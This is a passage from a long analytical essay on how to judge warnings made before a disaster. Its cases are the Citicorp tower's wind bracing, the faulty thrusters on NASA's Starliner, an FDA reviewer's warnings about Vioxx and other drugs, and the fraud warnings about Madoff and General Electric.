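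The researchers did not show that the tower was safe in head-on winds. They lacked a complete set of blueprints, so they chose their own sizes for the steel members, making them strong enough for a head-on wind. They did not model the bolted joints. If LeMessurier's staff had wrongly left out a safety factor, the real joints could have been too weak in wind from any direction. The analysis is good evidence against the reason he gave for the repairs, but it doesn't settle whether the building needed them.

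Duthinh later obtained the 1975 wind tunnel results, which partly answered the doubt about neighbouring buildings. LeMessurier had said in a lecture that the model included buildings within 2,000 feet, and the tests had still shown head-on winds exerting more overall force than diagonal winds. Duthinh attributes the alarm to LeMessurier adding together the effects of two head-on winds as if both peaked at the same instant, which doubles the stress in some braces. The peaks rarely coincide, and under the current American standard engineers count each load at 75% when two act together. This rule would still put one and a half times the load of a single head-on wind on those braces, so it was sensible to check the diagonal case.

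LeMessurier died in 2007, long before the reanalysis, so he could not reply to it. The reanalysis has not replaced the older account, since ENR still treats the danger as real.

### Whether the alarm was reasonable in 1978

LeMessurier had reason to doubt his conclusion. NIST argues that the 1970s tests should have shown the designers that head-on winds were the worse case. But those tests measured the force on the building as a whole, and computers of the time could not track the stress in each brace from moment to moment. LeMessurier had also consulted the person best placed to correct him, and that person agreed with him.

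The bank was right to pay for the welding, even though LeMessurier probably overstated the danger from diagonal winds. At odds of 1 in 55 a year, the chance of at least one storm that could bring down the tower in 50 years is about 60%. Someone who gave LeMessurier's whole calculation only a one in ten chance of being correct would still have put the danger at about 6%. The highest repair estimate in Morgenstern's article was $8 million, and the tower had cost $175 million, so the repair was worth paying for at a risk of 5% or more, even before counting anyone inside or nearby.

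The secrecy is harder to defend. It kept other engineers from checking the calculation for 17 years. Engineers Ireland noted that even after the story came out, LeMessurier's lectures did not come with his internal report or the wind tunnel tests.

### Starliner's faulty thrusters

In June 2024 the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, expecting to stay for about a week. As they approached the station, Starliner's computers shut down five of the small thrusters that steer it, and for a time the crew could not fully control the spacecraft. Four of the five thrusters started working again, and the capsule docked.

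Ground tests suggested that heat had made a Teflon part swell and block the flow of propellant. Engineers could not determine how much use the thrusters would tolerate on the way home, when they would have to hold Starliner steady while larger engines slowed it down. Boeing declared its confidence in the spacecraft on 2 August, but many at NASA were unconvinced. Ken Bowersox, who ran the agency's space operations, said "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" before something goes wrong, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

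NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, recalled that when staff were asked whether they had the data they needed for a good decision, most wanted more. Thiokol's engineers had been expected to prove that Challenger would fail, but in 2024 NASA treated the missing data as a reason to keep people off Starliner. It also had a safer alternative, a SpaceX capsule that could bring the astronauts back. On 24 August it decided to return Starliner empty, and Wilmore and Williams came home with SpaceX the following March.

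Starliner landed safely on 7 September. Two of the suspect thrusters ran hotter than expected but kept working. NASA officials acknowledged that the astronauts would have survived, and Steve Stich, the programme manager, said leaving them behind had still been the right decision.

Starliner's uncrewed return tested the warning more closely than anything that happened at Citicorp, because the capsule made the journey people feared. But one safe landing is weak evidence about the risk, as with Artemis II. NASA had also simplified the capsule's departure from the station, so a crewed return might have made different demands on the thrusters.

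On the way down, a thruster on Starliner's crew module failed to fire, which left the module's steering system unable to tolerate another failure, according to the NASA investigation findings reproduced by SpaceQ (2026). The fault showed that Starliner was less reliable than it should have been, but it did not show that the original warning had identified the right danger. This thruster was of a different design from the ones that had caused the alarm, and the investigators' leading theory was corrosion, not overheating.

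Two other findings support the warning better. The investigators found that Starliner's propulsion system had never met the requirement that it be able to bring the capsule out of orbit after any two faults. When they finished in November 2025, they could still name only the "most probable" causes of the thruster failures. Bowersox had claimed that NASA did not understand the thrusters well enough to trust them, and more than a year of further study had not removed the uncertainty. How likely the crew were to die remains unknown.

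NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that NASA chose this category because of the cost and the loss of control before docking. The classification is therefore little help in judging the decision about the return.

### How NASA and Boeing treated dissent

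Just after the decision, NASA officials said it had been unanimous. Stich described the debate as tense but denied that it had been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". But the investigators described yelling matches between Boeing and NASA officials over how to bring the crew home, Roulette reported for Reuters. Many interviewees saw no clear way to resolve disputes between teams, according to Ynetnews' *After 9 months in space, NASA report exposes failures*.

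Staff also thought that the leaders of Boeing and of NASA's commercial crew programme were too willing to take risks and "dismissive of dissenting views", SpaceQ reported. They complained that people shared data selectively. NASA teams outside the programme felt excluded from critical decisions, while those inside it felt overwhelmed by outsiders' input. Investigators gathered these perceptions after the event from people with reputations at stake, but they heard from both sides of the argument. NASA reached a defensible decision through a process that many participants distrusted, so heeding a warning is poor evidence that an organisation handles dissent well.

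NASA and Boeing also had an earlier chance to act. The Space Review reported that tests before Starliner's first flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might exceed the temperatures for which engineers had qualified them.

### How to score a heeded warning

An organisation that wants to know how often its internal warnings are right has to decide how to count the ones it acted on. Suppose it receives 100 warnings and acts on 20, and 4 of the 80 it ignores turn out to be right. The base rate is 4% if it counts all 20 as false alarms, 24% if it counts them all as correct, and 5% if it leaves them out. The 5% figure is probably too low, because managers tend to act on the warnings that look most convincing.

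Testing a random sample would narrow the range. If engineers examined 10 of the 20 heeded warnings and found that 3 had been right, the best estimate for all 20 would be 6, and the base rate would be about 10%. The sample has to be random, because otherwise people will re-examine only the famous cases. The estimate would be rough because the sample is small.

How to test a warning depends on what the person claimed. LeMessurier predicted a 40% increase in the load on particular braces, which other engineers could check decades later. Bowersox said that nobody knew how the thrusters would behave, which can be tested by checking whether anyone could have predicted their behaviour from the data available at the time. A new flight would not test that claim. NASA plans to fly Starliner without a crew in January 2027, according to Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly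 Crew in 2028*, but Boeing has been working on corrections since 2024, so a successful flight would be better evidence about those corrections than about the capsule that returned without its crew.

Later analysts also need records of a system as it was before it was fixed. For Citicorp, that means drawings of the joints as built, the calculations behind the bolts and the wind tunnel tapes. LeMessurier said he never knew who had done the calculations for the switch to bolts. Robertson had fitted the tower with strain gauges during the repairs. Comparing their readings with the wind's direction on ordinary windy days might have tested the 40% figure directly. Cutting out an old joint and pulling it apart in a laboratory could have shown how strong the bolts were.

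A record of the argument matters too, including each person's estimate of the risk and what would change their mind. It has to be made before the decision, because people's memories of a dispute tend to shift once they know how it ended. Starliner's investigators had to reconstruct much of their record from interviews that began months after the capsule landed.

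## One drug safety reviewer's warnings about seven medicines

David Graham warned about seven medicines while working on drug safety at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas the warnings about Challenger, the Citicorp tower and Artemis II came from different people. Some of Graham's warnings have held up much better than others.

Graham, a doctor and epidemiologist, had spent 20 years at the FDA when he testified to the Senate in November 2004 about Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the company had withdrawn seven weeks earlier. He said that at least five other drugs needed a serious look (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005). When a senator asked which ones, he named Accutane, Bextra, Crestor, Meridia and Serevent. He later urged the FDA to withdraw a seventh drug, the diabetes treatment Avandia.

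### The VIGOR trial and the naproxen explanation

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen, can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx (rofecoxib) acted more selectively, and Merck hoped it would spare the stomach. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 people had taken it with no visible rise in heart attacks or strokes. But the agency's medical reviewer had noted a theoretical risk of blood clots and said a larger database would be needed to settle the question.

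In 2000 Merck finished VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took a high dose of Vioxx and half took naproxen. The Vioxx group had about half as many stomach bleeds. However, 0.5% of them (roughly 20 people) had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group (roughly 4), according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

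VIGOR had no placebo group, because people with untreated arthritis would have been in too much pain to stay in the trial. The difference in heart attacks between the two drugs could therefore mean that Vioxx caused them, that naproxen prevented them, or that chance had played a part. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The argument had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot.

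But for Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Aspirin prevents about a quarter. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the senators that even if naproxen worked as well as aspirin, Vioxx must still have raised the risk almost fourfold. In that case, the fivefold gap between Vioxx and naproxen would leave Vioxx users with 5 × 0.75, or 3.75, times the risk of people taking neither drug.

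Early research also suggested a plausible way for Vioxx to do harm. Drugs of this type seemed to reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, without a matching reduction in the substances that promote them. Later evidence counted against naproxen as the explanation. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* summarises 23 observational studies, in which naproxen users had 0.97 times the cardiovascular risk of people not taking such drugs, and Vioxx users had 1.35 times the risk.

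The FDA had the VIGOR results by June 2000, but the heart risk did not appear on the Vioxx label until April 2002, and then under "precautions" rather than the more prominent "warnings".

### Graham's study and his supervisors' objections

VIGOR had tested only the high dose, and Graham estimated that at least 80% of Vioxx use was at lower doses. If those doses were dangerous too, the number of people harmed would be far larger. He therefore began a study with Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and healthcare provider with more than six million members in California.

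*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) draws on the records of 1.4 million people who had filled prescriptions for anti-inflammatory drugs between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The researchers matched each of them with up to four people of the same age, sex and region who had neither, and compared the drugs the two groups were taking at the time.

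High-dose Vioxx users had 3.58 times the odds of serious heart disease that users of Celebrex, the main rival drug, had. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.27 to 10.11, because the estimate was based on only ten patients and eight matched controls. At standard doses, the odds ratio was 1.47, with an interval of 0.99 to 2.17, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

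The ratio depended on the comparison group. Compared with people who had stopped taking anti-inflammatories, standard-dose users had a ratio of only 1.23, and users of all doses together had a ratio of 1.34. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* attributed the 1.34 figure to a correction in how the team had applied its entry criteria. The records also lacked reliable information on smoking and aspirin use. The researchers telephoned a sample of the matched patients and found no significant differences in either between users of the various drugs, which makes it less likely that smoking or aspirin use explained the result.

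In August 2004 Graham drafted a conference poster concluding that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, said that managers threatened to stop him presenting it unless he changed that conclusion. The head of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, suggested changing it because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. At a meeting in September, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug, a manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

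Sandra Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, gave a different account in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004). She said reviewers had questioned the study's design and statistics, which the poster did not explain. They also thought the data did not justify telling doctors never to use the high dose, when the label already advised limiting it to five days. Kweder said Graham revised his conclusion voluntarily, but Graham told the senators he had softened it because he feared the data would otherwise never be made public.

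A manager deciding whom to believe should have given some weight to the reviewers' statistical objection, because the high-dose figure rested on so few patients. The manager should have ignored their point about whether the FDA was contemplating a warning, since that had no bearing on whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

### The trial that ended Vioxx

Merck withdrew Vioxx because of APPROVe, a trial Graham had not known about. The trial tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel by comparing a standard dose with a placebo. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported that 46 of the 1,287 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking the placebo. That is about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 people, or 1.92 times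 the risk. Since a placebo cannot protect the heart, Merck's explanation for VIGOR could not account for this result.

Kweder had argued that placebo trials offered the best chance of measuring the risk, and APPROVe confirmed this. But waiting for it was harmful, because people kept taking Vioxx for more than four years after VIGOR. Senator John Breaux also pointed out that the FDA had never required a trial designed to test the heart risk. Kweder replied that heart attacks are hard to miss in any trial.

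At first, rofecoxib seemed to raise cardiovascular risk only after 18 months of treatment. A longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), put the overall risk at 1.79 times that of the placebo group, and its results were compatible with an early rise in risk.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used British medical records to test whether regulators could have found the danger of Vioxx sooner without a trial. They compared each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months, and could detect the danger within two years of launch. Comparing different patients took three years. Over the whole period, the estimated increase in risk was 83% with the first method and 18%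 with the second. The researchers knew which drug and which harms to look for, whereas a routine search across every drug would also have turned up many false alarms.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham's Kaiser results implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. Using the higher risks from VIGOR and APPROVe, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and thought 30% to 40% of those people had probably died. That would be about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. He compared the toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years.

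Kweder objected that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a model built on assumptions, and that the death rates in VIGOR's two groups had been equal. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* notes that VIGOR's extra heart attacks were non-fatal. Overall mortality in APPROVe was also similar in both groups, but neither trial had enough deaths to rule out an increase. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates a similar number of American heart attacks, about 100,000, but only about 10,000 deaths.

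Worldwide estimates are even less reliable. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra cases, which is what you get by multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 people by 80 million users. But the trial's participants were meant to take Vioxx for three years, while many patients took it briefly for acute pain. Graham's warning that Vioxx caused heart attacks is much better supported than his estimate of deaths.

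### The FDA's case for weighing benefits

Kweder also argued that nobody should judge Vioxx by heart attacks alone. It was the only anti-inflammatory with a clear stomach benefit, and bleeding ulcers can kill. Relative risks can mislead here, because VIGOR's fivefold increase in heart attacks amounted to four extra per 1,000 patients, and halving a more common danger could prevent more harm than that.

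Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher, replied that patients could take an older painkiller with a drug to protect the stomach and be almost as safe from bleeding, without the heart risk. His argument is stronger than a count of heart attacks because it compares Vioxx with what patients would otherwise have taken.

Kweder told the senators she had no reason to think the five drugs Graham named were more worrying than others. Fox News reported that her colleague Steven Galson said there was "no basis in fact" for Graham's claim that the country was virtually defenceless against another Vioxx. These reassurances were also predictions, so they can be checked against later events along with Graham's warnings.

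### Scoring the other six warnings

Graham's claims varied by drug. He told the senators that he had not fully evaluated all five, and the actions he wanted ranged from better studies of Bextra to restricted distribution of Accutane.

| Drug | Graham's claim | His evidence | What followed | Best later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accutane (acne) | Too many pregnant women were exposed to a cause of birth defects | A 20–25% risk of birth defects; weak controls had failed | Compulsory US registry from 2006 | Some pregnancies still occurred | Danger managed by restrictions |
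| Bextra (pain) | Heart risk like that of Vioxx | Similar type of drug; reanalysed trial data | Withdrawn in 2005 | More heart attacks in trials after bypass surgery | Danger confirmed in those patients |
| Crestor (cholesterol) | More kidney failure and muscle damage than rival drugs | No figures in his testimony | Stayed on sale with dosing cautions | The JUPITER trial (2008) found fewer heart attacks and strokes, and no significant excess of muscle disease | Mostly not borne out |
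| Meridia (weight loss) | Raised blood pressure and stroke risk for little benefit | Most patients stopped within about a month | Withdrawn in 2010 | In the SCOUT trial (2010), 11.4% had serious heart problems or strokes, against 10.0% on placebo | Danger confirmed in high-risk patients |
| Serevent (asthma) | More deaths from asthma | A British trial and a US trial that stopped early | Stronger warnings; from 2010, not for use alone in asthma | More deaths in the US trial; no clear excess of serious events in later trials with a steroid | Danger managed by restrictions |
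| Avandia (diabetes) | Heart risk too high to keep it on sale | Pooled trials with few heart attacks | Withdrawn in Europe and restricted in the US in 2010; US restrictions later lifted | More heart failure; no clear increase in heart attacks | Heart attack risk still disputed |

The Accutane case is little help in judging Graham's ability to spot a hidden danger, because everyone accepted that the drug caused birth defects. He and the FDA disagreed about whether the controls on its use worked. Doctors put a yellow sticker on the prescription to certify that a patient was not pregnant, and Graham said nobody checked whether they had done the tests.

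Graham told the Senate that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs in his career and that only two were still on the market. This 83% withdrawal rate doesn't measure how often he was right about a drug's dangers, because companies also drop drugs over lawsuits or poor sales, and his own advice had contributed to many of the withdrawals. Roche stopped selling Accutane in 2009, citing business reasons, while generic versions stayed on sale. The FDA's reasons for wanting Bextra withdrawn included severe skin reactions as well as the heart risk.

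Even so, Graham's list of five drugs did better than Kweder's answer suggested it would. She had testified that companies withdrew 2.7% of approved drugs over the long run, but safety concerns ended sales of two of his five within six years. The gap is large, although five is a tiny sample and his testimony had drawn attention to all of them. The fraud warnings in the next section more directly test how far to trust someone who has been right before.

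### How certain a regulator should be

Graham used Serevent to criticize the FDA's standard of proof. Before the agency approved the drug, a British trial had shown more asthma deaths among its users, with what he called 90% certainty, but the FDA wanted 95%. By that standard, he said, the agency would treat a gun with bullets in 90 of its 100 chambers as unloaded.

The analogy is based on a misreading of the statistics. A result at the 90% level means a harmless drug would produce a difference that large only one time in ten. The chance that the drug is dangerous also depends on how common such dangers are. Suppose 5 drugs in 100 have a particular danger. A test that detects 4 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 95 will flag about 14 drugs, of which only 4, or roughly 30%, are dangerous.

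His conclusion is sounder than his analogy, because a 30% chance that a drug kills people is probably well above the threshold for acting if safer treatments exist.

### How the case against Avandia weakened

Avandia, the brand name of rosiglitazone, lowers blood sugar. Several early trials had recorded more heart problems among people taking it, and in 2000 European regulators asked for a long-term safety trial, RECORD. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this type of drug, reports that in 2007, before RECORD's results arrived, Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 smaller trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so it barely excluded no effect.

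That July the FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that Avandia increased heart risk, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. Graham wanted it withdrawn, but most of the panel evidently thought a useful drug could be worth a probable danger.

Heart attacks were rare in the trials, so the pooled figure was fragile. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later collection of 54 trials. In 15 of them nobody had a major heart problem or stroke, and in 21 others only one group had any. In two-thirds of the trials, a higher proportion of control patients than Avandia patients dropped out. If researchers stopped recording events when people dropped out, they had more time to see heart attacks among those on Avandia.

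*Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under other, arguably better, methods. Friedrich and colleagues did a similar reanalysis, and two critics replied in *Rosiglitazone* that the estimated risk was much the same whichever method was used. Both sides could be right, since an estimate can stay near 1.4 while its margin of error widens to include no effect.

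The results of RECORD, which had 4,447 patients, came out in 2009. They showed no increase in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. But patients and doctors knew who was taking Avandia, which could have affected how they reported symptoms. In 2010 European regulators took the drug off the market and the FDA severely restricted it. At the FDA's request, researchers at Duke University then re-examined RECORD's data and confirmed the original findings. The FDA announced in 2013 that it would lift the restrictions.

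Avandia increased heart failure in both RECORD and a 2007 analysis of four long trials. Its effect on heart attacks is less clear. *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* calls RECORD's evidence on heart attacks inconclusive, so the trial weakened Graham's case without proving him wrong. Someone who scored him in 2011 by regulators' actions would have counted Avandia as a clear success.

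### What set the stronger warnings apart

The warning about Vioxx was easier to credit because a fivefold difference in risk is hard to explain away. Merck's explanation required naproxen to be several times as effective as aspirin, whereas uneven dropout or a different statistical method might account for much of the 43% increase in risk reported for Avandia. But a small effect can still be real, as with Meridia, which raised the risk by only about a seventh in SCOUT. Detecting that increase took a trial of more than 10,000 people.

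A good comparison group mattered at least as much. Graham told the Senate that Crestor was the only drug of its kind to cause acute kidney failure, but he gave no rates for similar patients taking something else. Without those rates, nobody could tell how many of the patients would have had kidney failure anyway. He was still better placed than a nurse worried about a single patient, because he could check the records of more than a million people. For Serevent, he could cite trials that randomly assigned patients to treatments.

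A plausible mechanism was of limited use in judging the warning. Vioxx's effect on clotting made the danger easier to believe, but naproxen's effect on clotting did the same for Merck's explanation. Naproxen's effect was far too weak to produce the difference in VIGOR, which counted against Merck.

Agreement between studies is persuasive only if they rest on different evidence. By 2004 the case against high-dose Vioxx included a randomised trial and several studies of patient records, which had different weaknesses from the trial. The 2007 analyses of Avandia drew on many of the same trials, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

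Anyone could have checked these features before the outcome was known, but choosing them after seeing how seven cases ended may make them look more reliable than they are. They are better for judging how much to trust an estimate than for showing that a drug is safe. When the evidence is weak and the possible harm is serious, a regulator can ask for a better study. The FDA did this with Serevent in the 1990s, partly because of Graham's earlier work. The resulting trial enrolled about 26,000 people, and 13 people on Serevent died of asthma, compared with 3 on a placebo.

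## Fraud warnings about Madoff, General Electric and Citigroup's mortgages

In 2000 Harry Markopolos, a specialist in financial options, began telling the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the fund manager Bernard Madoff was probably a fraud. In December 2008 Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a manager pays existing investors with money from new ones. In 2019 Markopolos accused General Electric (GE) of an accounting fraud bigger than Enron's, but regulators have confirmed much less of what he said about GE than about Madoff. Markopolos was an outsider to both companies. But some SEC staff had their own doubts about Madoff, and Richard Bowen of Citigroup warned internally about the mortgages his bank was buying.

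### Why Madoff's returns looked impossible

In November 1999 the investment firm Rampart asked its employee Markopolos to work out how Madoff earned his returns. Four hours of analysis convinced him that Madoff was lying, according to his *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme*. The SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) include a submission from that year containing his reasoning.

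Madoff said he bought 30 to 35 large American stocks that together tracked the S&P 100 index. He also said he bought put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and sold call options, which oblige the seller to pay if it rises above another level. The puts would have limited his losses, and selling the calls would have helped pay for the puts but capped his gains. Between the two levels, the portfolio should still have risen and fallen with the market.

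Markopolos's firm had run a product similar to Madoff's, and it had lost money in months when the market fell, though less than the market did. But Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 26. In August 1998 the index lost 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%.

Madoff's strategy also needed more options than he could plausibly have traded. Madoff said his options covered the full value of his stocks. On 2 May 2000 each index option covered about $78,000 of stock, and 102,745 call contracts were outstanding on the Chicago exchange, enough to cover about $8 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff was using the strategy to manage between $3 billion and $7 billion, so he would have needed between 38% and 88% of those calls, a share large enough for other traders to notice.

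Employees of another investment firm had considered whether Madoff might be buying options privately from banks instead, but they could not think of anyone who would take the other side of so many trades. SEC examiners found their emails in April 2004.

Markopolos gave the SEC three possibilities: Madoff was extraordinarily talented or lucky, he was making real money in some undisclosed way, or he was running a Ponzi scheme. The most likely undisclosed method was front-running, using advance knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. Madoff had that knowledge because he also ran a large brokerage. Using a standard formula, Markopolos estimated that seeing orders 15 minutes early was worth about 12 cents on a $46 share. He argued that such a brief advantage could not produce steady gains for years.

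He also admitted he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions", and kept hearsay separate from his calculations. By 2005 he had listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

Some of what he wrote made him easy to dismiss. He offered to join an SEC team undercover, with a disguise and a new identity, and said his family might be in danger. He also claimed that whenever he had thought a company's figures were too good to be true, there had been fraud. An official might reasonably have found this alarming, but it had no bearing on whether he was right about the number of options outstanding in Chicago.

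### The checks SEC staff did not finish

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, according to its inspector general's 2009 *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. It carried out two investigations and three examinations of his investment business but never confirmed with an independent source that he was making the trades he reported.

SEC staff could most easily have checked Madoff's holdings with the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records how many shares each brokerage holds. Consultants compared DTC records with Madoff's paperwork after he confessed, for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). On 26 January 2005, his firm held 90,200 shares in 14 large companies, but his paperwork for a single client, the Fairfield Sentry fund, showed 35.7 million shares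 in the same companies. Staff could also have asked the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which collected trading data from brokers.

SEC staff started several such checks.

| Year | What staff did | Where they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Looked at DTC records | They got the records from Madoff, not from DTC |
| 2003 | Drafted a letter asking NASD for his trading data | They never sent it, because they thought reviewing the data would take too long |
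| 2005 | Asked Barclays, which he said handled his trades | Barclays reported no recent activity, and nobody pursued it |
| 2006 | Asked NASD about his options on a certain date | NASD found none, and nobody pursued it |
| 2006 | Obtained his DTC account number | They never contacted DTC |

Madoff expected the last of these to end his fraud within days. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* quotes an interview in which he recalled thinking, "Monday morning they'll call DTC and this will be over".

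Checking DTC's records would not have resolved every question. Madoff sometimes claimed to hold only US Treasury bills, which he could have kept abroad, and he told examiners that he traded in Europe before American markets opened. But few people traded American shares in Europe at that hour, so his claim to have bought and sold hundreds of thousands of shares in each company should have raised more suspicion.

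Kotz found no evidence that friendship or money had influenced the staff. The staff were inexperienced, and the examiners were looking for front-running. Benefits Canada reported that the attorney who did most of the work on the 2006 investigation had recently left law school and had never led one. When examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, they usually asked him to explain and accepted his answer.

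If checking with the Depository Trust Company (DTC) would have cost $100,000 in staff time and could have saved investors $1 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of fraud was enough to justify it. Markopolos later told Congress that the SEC could have stopped Madoff in 2000, when the scheme was under $7 billion. By the time Madoff confessed, potential losses had reached $50 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*.

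The unfinished investigations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured people who might otherwise have stayed away. Several private firms had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest, although they had no power to demand records. *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (Markopolos, 2009) contains an email from Markopolos to an SEC official with a second-hand account of one such check. An investor compared Madoff's trade tickets with the market's published record of options trades, found that none matched, and withdrew. Any client could have made the same comparison.

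### Doubts inside the SEC

Genevievette Walker-Lightfoot, a lawyer on the SEC's examination staff, noticed in 2004 that too many of Madoff's share trades were not completed the usual three business days after they were agreed, she told White (2012), in *Whistle Blown*. She emailed a supervisor that Madoff's information didn't add up and suggested questions to ask him. Her superiors moved her to an inquiry into mutual funds, the Los Angeles Times' *SEC lawyer raised Madoff concerns but was rebuffed* reported, and the team never returned to the Madoff examination.

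Odd settlement dates could have had an innocent explanation, such as sloppy paperwork, and Walker-Lightfoot did not claim to have found a Ponzi scheme. But she had Madoff's trade records, and her agency could compel him to answer. In the following year's examination, another examiner wrote a note asking who was selling Madoff his options. The examiner dropped the question after Madoff said he no longer used options, although Madoff's investors had heard otherwise.

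Some SEC officials in Boston took Markopolos seriously. Time reported that Markopolos believed the branch chief, Mike Garrity, would have sent inspectors the next day if Madoff had been in his region. Madoff was in New York, so in October 2005 Garrity's colleague John Dugan recommended passing the case to the office there. Dugan's email appears in *Madoff Investment Securities* (Calamari, Dugan and Ricciardi, 2005).

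Staff in New York had just finished their own examination. One of them, Peter Lamore, wrote that the informant, Markopolos, was on "a fishing expedition" and wanted to make money by exposing a fraud. His supervisor, John Nee, replied that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does", but that a Ponzi scheme seemed unlikely. The exchange appears in *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005). Lamore also thought he understood Madoff's business better than Markopolos did, and he had seen more of it, but much of his information came from Madoff.

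### The accusation against General Electric

In August 2019 Markopolos and a partner, John McPherson, published a 175-page report accusing GE of hiding $38 billion in losses. About $29 billion of the alleged losses concerned insurance policies that pay for long-term care, such as nursing homes, according to Institutional Investor's *Bigger Than Enron Harry Markopolos Sets His Sights on General Electric*. Markopolos said GE needed to set aside another $18.5 billion in cash immediately and take a further $10.5 billion charge when accounting rules changed. He said GE should already have recorded the other $9.1 billion, a loss on its stake in Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company.

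He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that the losses would "destroy GE's balance sheet", and The Irish Times' *GE shares tumble after Madoff investigator alleges $38bn fraud* quoted him calling the company a bankruptcy waiting to happen. GE's shares fell by as much as 15% that day.

Markopolos was working with a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls. Energy Voice reported that Larry Culp, GE's chief executive, called the report "market manipulation" and said that Markopolos and an undisclosed hedge fund partner stood to gain from it. According to Fortune (2019), Culp also complained that Markopolos had not checked his facts with GE. GE then sent investors a detailed letter defending its accounts.

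In December 2020 GE agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors. According to the SEC's announcement, reproduced in *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations*, nearly half the profits of GE's power business in the first three quarters of 2017 came from lowering earlier estimates of its costs. GE had not explained this to investors. BloombergQuint's *GE Fined $200 Million in SEC Probe of Power, Insurance Units* reports that GE had also cut its forecasts of long-term care claims without disclosing how uncertain those forecasts were.

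These findings support Markopolos's general suspicion of GE's insurance accounts, but not his figures. The SEC penalised GE for failing to disclose information between 2015 and 2017, but did not find a $29 billion shortfall in its insurance reserves. The charges concerned GE's power and insurance businesses, not Baker Hughes. Markopolos's report did not prompt the investigation, which the SEC had opened well before, after GE announced a $6.2 billion insurance charge (Claims Journal, 2020).

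Sixteen months after Markopolos described GE's collapse as impending, the company was still in business. Its shares had been worth about $9 before his report, judging from the early fall described in *GE stock drops as whistleblower levels accounting accusations* (Robinson, 2019), and stood at $11.25 on the day of the settlement. The higher price doesn't prove that GE had set aside enough for its insurance policies, since claims on them can arrive over decades.

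The GE accusation was also much harder to check. DTC could confirm whether Madoff's shares existed, but the cost of GE's policies depended on how many customers would need care, for how long and at what price. Competent actuaries can disagree about that by billions of dollars without anyone committing fraud. For that reason, checking facts with GE would have been sensible, whereas SEC staff went wrong by asking Madoff to explain himself.

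### Whether a financial motive makes a warning less credible

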